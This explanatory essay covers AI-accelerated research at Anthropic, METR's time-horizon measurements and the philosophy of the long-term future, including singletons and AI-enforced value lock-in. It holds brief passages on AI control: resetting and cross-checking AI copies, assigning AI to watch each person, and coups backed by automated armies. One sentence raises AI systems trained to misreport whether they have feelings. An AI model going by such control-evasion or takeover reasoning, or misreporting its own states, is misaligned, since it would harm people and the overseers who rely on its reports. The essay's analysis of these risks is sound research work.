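Outside evidence on open-ended research is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way.

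Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The judges had worked on the same questions themselves, so they knew the subject well but may have had firm views about what a good answer looked like. Still, the results suggest that writing code was no longer the agents' main weakness. AI has also had some success with whole projects. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, but they also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

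### What a time horizon measures

METR compares models of very different ability by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measured how long the tasks take people by timing programmers it hired, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes people about eight hours.

| Model | Approximate time horizon |
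|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

The hours refer to how long a task takes a human. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task much faster, but it would still fail at about half of such tasks. Anthropic reports that the horizon has lately doubled about every four months, up from a pace of every seven months, and that the trend looks the same if models have to succeed 80 percent of the time.

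The latest values are unreliable because METR's tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. METR estimates a horizon by finding the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, which it can't do if the model still solves most of the longest tasks. If a test suite had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success would change the measured rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR therefore gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, which it placed at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

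Longer tasks would fix that problem, but a horizon would still measure performance only on well-defined software tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research project, but they did not produce research that the project's original authors would accept.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the document. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speed-up above twofold plausible. According to the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which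 describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

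The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, then the speedup from AI alone was about 1.7 times.

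The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the journalists Chan and Huamani report METR's own caveats that the acceleration might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper.

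Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and he promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

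In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A twofold speed-up is still far from an intelligence explosion, and METR's staff did not think AI could yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

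METR's estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic had not released. In August and September 2025, 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) already expected companies or governments to keep the systems most capable of AI research increasingly to themselves. One reason was competition, since a company that sells such a system also speeds up its rivals. Another was that computers serving customers can't run experiments at the same time.

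Seventeen of the 25 also predicted that AI would first master coding and then move on to AI research, which roughly matches what has happened since. The participants disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues sought out people who had worked on related subjects, and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part, so this is not a fair estimate of opinion in the field.

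Political and industry leaders have disagreed over how to respond. In a June paper, Anthropic asked for the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Fortune (2026) described this as urging an industry-wide pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia thought companies could pace themselves safely, while President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

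### Why most of the code is not most of the progress

Claude writes more than four-fifths of Anthropic's code, but the company's models improve only about twice as fast as before. These figures are compatible, partly because much of Claude's code adds to what engineers used to write instead of replacing it. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 640, at most 100 of Claude's lines can replace lines the engineer used to write, so at least 540 are additional.

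How much AI systems help depends on what they do. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. But some of the extra work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, so without Claude it would probably never have been done.

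Faster coding also shifts the bottleneck to other parts of research. Anthropic found that its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it, and that they had more ideas than they could pursue. By Amdahl's law, doing 26 percent of the work instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, the gain can be larger because Claude also helps with much of the remaining work.

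The need for computing power also limits the gain. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise productivity about 40-fold, roughly ten times its effect at the time, to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about fivefold. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that salaries make up a third of development costs implies a figure between the two.

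The table is based on the assumption that progress grows as a fixed power of labour speed. For example, if labour has to be 8 times faster to double progress, that power is 1/3, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

| Basis of the estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Pace of progress if labour is 12 times faster | Labour speed-up needed for 1.7 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 1.6 | 17 |
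| Labour's share of costs | 8 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The third column uses a factor of 12 because staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in 2026 reported that gain on average. They had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These reports are weak evidence because METR gathered the newer ones through informal Slack polls and interviews, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already asked the company to survey more people and offer more finely graded answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

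If staff overestimate their gains, the true figure is below 12. Anthropic's estimate would then be hard to reconcile with METR's, since it requires labour to be about 17 times faster. The other two rows fit a smaller gain of three to five times. Anthropic may therefore have underestimated how much progress would speed up when labour is faster, unless METR has credited AI with gains that had other causes.

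### Signs that an explosion is starting, or failing to start

If the doubling of the pace is a one-time change, Anthropic will make about as much progress each year as it used to make in two. In an intelligence explosion, the pace would keep rising, and it would have to increase another fivefold before a year brought as much progress as a decade did at the old pace.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for a sudden jump in Anthropic's scores. The company might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have spent unusually heavily on training, which brings gains sooner but at a rate it can't sustain. AI might also be learning general skills that help with many benchmarks at once. One impressive model would not be enough to tell these explanations apart.

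A real acceleration in AI capabilities can have causes other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to past data and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. A new type of model can speed up progress even if people invented it with little help from AI.

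More informative observations would come from inside the companies:

| What to observe | If an explosion is starting | If it is failing to start |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress, after allowing for growth in staff and computing power | Rises over several model generations | Settles at about twice the old rate, or falls back |
| Software efficiency with computing power held fixed | Doubles in less and less time | Takes as long or longer to double |
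| Work that needs people | AL5 work appears and spreads | Review and choice of direction still hold up projects |
| Open-ended research | Experts accept agents' results, and the methods work in the largest models | Success stays mostly in tasks with automatic scoring |
| Time between model generations | Keeps shrinking, including for initial training | Stops shrinking while the gain per generation stays the same or falls |

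The first two rows matter most, because the others could change without speeding up progress. For example, AL5 work could spread through routine engineering while a shortage of computers delayed experiments. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement.

The public would probably see any of these signs late, because companies use their best models before releasing them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report the share of research contributions that AI makes and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. They also want companies to disclose how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, which would help show whether extra AI labour is still producing faster progress.

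## What such minds would mean for the far future, 2003 to 2026

If AI progress becomes explosive, the minds it produces could last for millions of years, even though the change itself might be over within a few. Philosophers therefore ask what such minds would mean for the far future, and whether anything people do now could affect that future.

### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

Stars radiate almost all their energy into empty space. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives a civilisation could support if it captured that energy across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He uses three rough figures:

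- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- With advanced nanotechnology, a computer that ran on one star's energy could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

The stars could therefore power about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that computers could house minds, he also considers ten billion biological people around each star, in which case delay still means more than 10¹³ fewer lives per second.

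The first estimate is 10¹⁵ times the second, so nearly all of its value depends on whether digital minds would be conscious and have lives worth living. Both estimates assume that no other civilisation has already claimed the stars.

Longer lifespans would change these figures. If each mind lived for 10,000 years instead of 100, the same computers would support a hundredth as many lives per century, but just as many years of experience. For a utilitarian who adds up well-being, long life adds no value by itself, because it only divides the same years among fewer minds. It does add value if death is a harm in its own right, or if the later centuries of a life are better than the early ones.

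Bostrom advises utilitarians to concentrate on reducing existential risk rather than on developing technology as fast as possible. Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. A delay in technology loses a small part of the future, while such a catastrophe could lose all of it. If the future would last a billion years, raising the probability that it happens by one percentage point is worth ten million years of it, which is longer than any plausible delay to space settlement.

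The meaning of his title phrase has shifted in the same direction. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use it to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, or does so badly, rather than the loss from delay.

### Four kinds of future

In the first of Bostrom's four families of futures, humanity goes extinct. In the second, civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering. In the third, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level. The fourth is posthumanity, and Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, says a civilisation has reached it if at least one of these conditions holds:

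- Its population exceeds a trillion.
- Life expectancy exceeds 500 years.
- A large fraction of people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum.
- Most people have almost complete control over what they see, hear and feel, most of the time.
- Psychological suffering is rare.
- Some other change of similar size has taken place.

A posthuman civilisation needn't contain any posthuman minds, because a trillion people with ordinary brains would qualify as one. A life expectancy of about 500 years would also be enough. Bostrom notes that someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years.

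He argues that the middle two families become less likely over longer periods. Suppose civilisation collapses and recovers every 10,000 years, and each cycle has a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction or posthumanity. After a million years, the chance that the cycles are still going is about 1 in 38,000. A plateau could last longer, especially under a government that used surveillance to prevent change. But if people merely chose to stop developing technology, every country would have to make that choice and keep to it for tens of thousands of years.

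Extinction and posthumanity are therefore the most likely long-run outcomes, though partly because Bostrom defines posthumanity broadly. A civilisation that cured depression and changed little else might count. The argument gives reason to expect some great change if humanity survives, but not superintelligence or near-immortality in particular.

### Thorstad on very large estimates

David Thorstad disputes the enormous value that some philosophers assign to reducing existential risk. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that surviving this century is worth little if humanity is likely to die out soon afterwards.

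If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that average to five. With a constant risk of 1 percent, it would raise the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so a pessimist about extinction has no more to gain from a safe century than an optimist.

A smaller reduction is worth correspondingly less. If the risk this century fell from 20 to 19 percent and later risks stayed at 20 percent, humanity would gain an average of five years, compared with ten million in Bostrom's calculation.

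The usual reply is that the danger will not stay constant. Bostrom argues that the next few centuries might be a critical period, because afterwards superintelligent planning might prevent disasters, settlements around many stars would be hard to destroy together, and any technology that was going to cause a catastrophe would probably have done so already. If the risk is 20 percent this century and one in a million in every later century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point increases the expected survival time by a million years.

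Thorstad accepts that such a drop would change the result but finds the arguments for expecting one weak. The future will be astronomically long only if the risk falls to a tiny level and stays there. Settlements in space would help against asteroids, but perhaps not against a hostile AI that could follow people from one to the next. Backup copies of a mind might not protect against such an AI either.

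He also objects that many estimates count how many people the universe could hold rather than how many will exist. Birth rates in rich countries suggest that people with more resources don't always have more children. Digital minds might not follow this pattern, since copying one could take minutes, but reaching 10³⁸ of them would still require someone to want that many.

His criticism succeeds against anyone who multiplies a small reduction in risk by the largest possible population and treats the result as an expected value, but it doesn't show that the true value is small. Even a 1 percent chance that the risk falls permanently to one in a million per century would make the extra percentage point of safety worth about 10,000 years. The true value therefore depends on the probability of a very safe future, and there is little evidence either way about that.

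### A single decision-maker

A world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level might make the future safer. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls this a singleton. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation.

A singleton could be a world government, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. It might also contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does.

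A singleton could stop arms races and prevent a race to settle space that burned up resources everyone might have shared. But if it became oppressive or incompetent, no other state could overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He observes that people have organised themselves into ever larger groups, from bands of hunters to nation states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence, because large political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires dissolved. A decisive lead in AI seems a more plausible route, since the leader could use it to stop rivals from catching up. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance and control of minds might last for ever.

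### How values could last for millions of years

This kind of permanence is called lock-in, a state in which the values or institutions that govern the future cannot change for a very long time. *What is lock in* quotes a 2021 definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which values are locked in if an AI singleton holds them and they never change.

Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that his case was rather hand-wavy. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes a more careful case. It assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, but not that AI is superintelligent. It begins with the reasons past regimes have fallen.

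| Cause of change | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | Later communist leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop human ageing |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Major inventions might run out, or a dominant power might be too far ahead for one to matter |
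| Rebellion | Soldiers or police change sides | Loyal AI systems could do their work |

Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Rulers who didn't age would still face invasions and coups, so an army that never changed sides would probably do more to keep a regime in power than a cure for ageing would.

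The first step towards lock-in is to store the values. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about cloning. An institution could instead preserve a mind, either an emulation of a founder or an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. When a new problem arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask it.

The record must then stay accurate. A damaged copy may look like a good one, so the institution compares several and keeps whatever most of them agree on. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of getting a particular bit wrong between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five, it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with nine, about once in 80 million. Keeping the copies far apart also prevents a local disaster from destroying them all.

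Next, the institution needs AI systems that reliably act on the stored values. Nobody yet knows how to build them, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's companies do, because it could use AI of only human ability, spend decades testing it, and ban faster but less trustworthy systems.

Even loyal systems might change as they learned, so the institution would often reset them to a version it had already tested. It could have less experienced copies supervise the others. For an important decision, it could give many copies of the original mind the same facts in different orders. If their answers depended on the order, the institution would know that something had gone wrong.

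Finally, the institution has to survive. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying human civilisation or killing everyone. AI systems could survive many of these disasters, because they don't need crops and could use nuclear power if dust blocked the sun. To guard against rebellion, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to one human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. If prices fell sixfold per decade, the slowest rate in the paper, the yearly cost would drop to about $2,400 in twenty years.

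Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to create such a society.

They do give reasons to expect some people to try to build lasting institutions. If AI greatly sped up wars and political upheavals, rulers might need far more stable institutions just to survive an ordinary lifetime. Rulers who expected to live for thousands of years would have even more reason to want them. A group could also start with a system designed to last decades and gradually strengthen it, without ever deciding to make it permanent.

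### How lock-in could fail

A mind must keep learning to deal with new problems, but learning may change how it sees its goals. Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't rule out every source of drift. A cautious institution could forbid whole areas of philosophy, or even stop all technological progress. If it stopped progress too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable.

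Reflection might also lead many different institutions to similar values. Founders could then still lock in their particular values, but only if their successors refused to think about some questions.

Rivals are a more immediate obstacle. Much of the argument depends on one institution already having overwhelming military and economic power. If several powers compete instead, each may have to adopt the technology and forms of organisation the others are using, whether or not these suit its founders' values. However, two AIs with the goal of spreading different religions might be equally good at running factories, so competition between them would change their methods but needn't favour either goal.

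Distance makes central control impossible in space. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so the answer to a question sent from one side to the other would take at least 200,000 years to arrive. Finnveden and colleagues argue that each expedition could still carry an exact copy of the values, along with rules for resolving disputes when settlements met again.

This reply depends on a very low error rate. If a million settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away in any thousand years, on average one would break away every thousand years. A settlement that broke away early and grew quickly could become a rival. Lock-in across a galaxy therefore needs either almost perfect copying or settlements that can contain a neighbour that breaks away.

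Stored values also need interpreting. Suppose the founders wanted all important decisions to be democratic, and a thousand years later a citizen makes a million copies of herself. The founders' written values don't settle whether she gets one vote or a million. A preserved mind could answer, but the founders might have disagreed about it, so part of what lasts would be the judgement of whichever mind they chose to preserve.

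These objections are strongest against permanent control of a whole galaxy. Few of them apply to a regime that lasts ten thousand years on one planet, which would still be a disaster if its values were bad.

### A century of progress in a decade

An intelligence explosion could force people to rush decisions that have long-lasting effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will more likely than not compress a century of technological progress into ten years or less. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

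People would notice the difference because they would not also think and act ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over those ten years. They raise this estimate to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and equipment shortages. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort, which is a thousand times the higher estimate.

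That margin is less reliable than it looks, since extra researchers may not speed up slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress doesn't have to include every field, so advances in mathematics and computing could make up for slow ones in medicine. This may be true of average progress across fields, but a century's progress in mathematics would not cure ageing. People could face new weapons and new forms of surveillance well before they had much longer lives.

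MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that more matters than whether people can control superintelligent AI, because even a controlled AI would not solve everything else. Some problems will arrive before it does, such as new biological weapons or a coup by whoever commands an automated army. Some solutions also have to be in place beforehand, including agreements to share power and reforms to slow-moving institutions.

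Rivals have more reason to agree to share power while each fears that another might win. A company or country that had already built a superintelligence could ask it for excellent advice about sharing power and then ignore the advice. Rivals may also have more reason to agree on rules for claiming resources in space before anyone has a lead, since early claimants could use theirs to keep others out.

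Other decisions might be better left until later. People know very little about which digital minds would be conscious, and a detailed legal code written now could lock in a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on the rights of digital beings to begin early, but a temporary rule with a fixed review date would fit their argument better than a permanent one.

They also describe technologies that could make decisions irreversible. Two countries might build AI systems that enforced a treaty even after both regretted it. Parents might alter their own minds so they could never lose their faith, and do the same to their children. Such commitments could prevent wars, but they could also bind people who never agreed to them.

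### How long people now alive should wait

The case for safety over speed is different for someone who cares mainly about people who already exist. On this person-affecting view, human extinction is bad because of what it does to them, not because trillions of possible people would never be born. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that the loss from sudden extinction would then be about 40 years of life per person on average, which would be a huge disaster but comparable in scale to poverty and disease.

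People now alive might live for many centuries if they survived until medicine could stop ageing. Because they could gain so much, someone with a person-affecting view has a reason to want advanced technology soon.

Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone immediately or give each person a life expectancy of 1,000 years, that of someone who stays biologically 20. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. Building it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 96 percent.

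However, the choice is usually between now and later, not now and never. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the population, so a year's delay would deny them the chance of a longer life. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe now, waiting a year is worthwhile on this view if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A cut of one point would justify a delay of about 20 months. In Bostrom's calculation for utilitarians who also count future people, the same cut justified a delay of ten million years.

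Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that high risks are often worth accepting, but that safety work can justify some delay. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

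The result depends on how much a very long life is worth. If a person thought only the first hundred years had any value, the highest acceptable risk in the simple example would fall from 96 to 60 percent. It would fall further if superintelligence couldn't cure ageing, or if ordinary medical research might cure it without superintelligence.

The calculation also averages over people who would choose differently. A healthy child might live to see a slower, safer cure for ageing, but someone aged 85 probably wouldn't. A catastrophe would kill people of all ages, including those who had never agreed to the gamble, and even someone with a person-affecting view can object to that. Anyone who gives future generations substantial weight will usually favour a longer wait if the extra time reduces the risk.

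### Whether replacing humans would be a loss

Bostrom distinguishes two ways humanity could end. People could die out and leave no successors, or they could change so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*. He defines an existential disaster in terms of intelligent life from Earth rather than humans, so the second ending would not necessarily be one.

Some AI researchers welcome the prospect of AI succeeding humans. Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued in recent years that people should prepare for this succession instead of trying to prevent it. On this view, people have always expected their descendants to differ from them and take over, and it matters little whether those descendants have human bodies.

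The comparison with children assumes a peaceful change. If machines killed people to take their place, the victims would still lose their lives, however admirable the machines were. A case in which nobody dies early is harder to judge. For example, people might gradually choose to upload their minds or have no children, until after several centuries only posthuman minds remain.

Even then, the successors might not be conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit from them. A utilitarian who valued experience would consider that outcome as empty of value as extinction. It might also be hard to detect. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that companies have commercial reasons to build some AI systems that act as if they have feelings, and to train others to deny having any. What the systems said about themselves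 would then be poor evidence of whether they were conscious.

If the successors were conscious and happier than people, a utilitarian should prefer them. Bernard Williams rejected this way of thinking in "The Human Prejudice", published after his death. He imagined well-meaning aliens who concluded that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought it would be reasonable for people to side with humanity. His argument resembles Nicholas Agar's defence of distinctively human goods.

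People have also used loyalty to their own group to excuse terrible treatment of outsiders, so such loyalty can't justify everything. But someone can want humanity to continue without thinking that other minds matter less, much as parents don't want to exchange their child for a more gifted one. If this is right, the end of humanity would be a loss even if the minds that followed had better lives.

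The two sides needn't disagree much about what to do. By Bostrom's count of the stars, posthuman minds could leave people the whole solar system and give up only one star in ten trillion. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by agreeing to this, and people who wanted to remain human could do so. The conflict would be sharper in the early years, while posthuman minds and people still shared one planet's land and energy.
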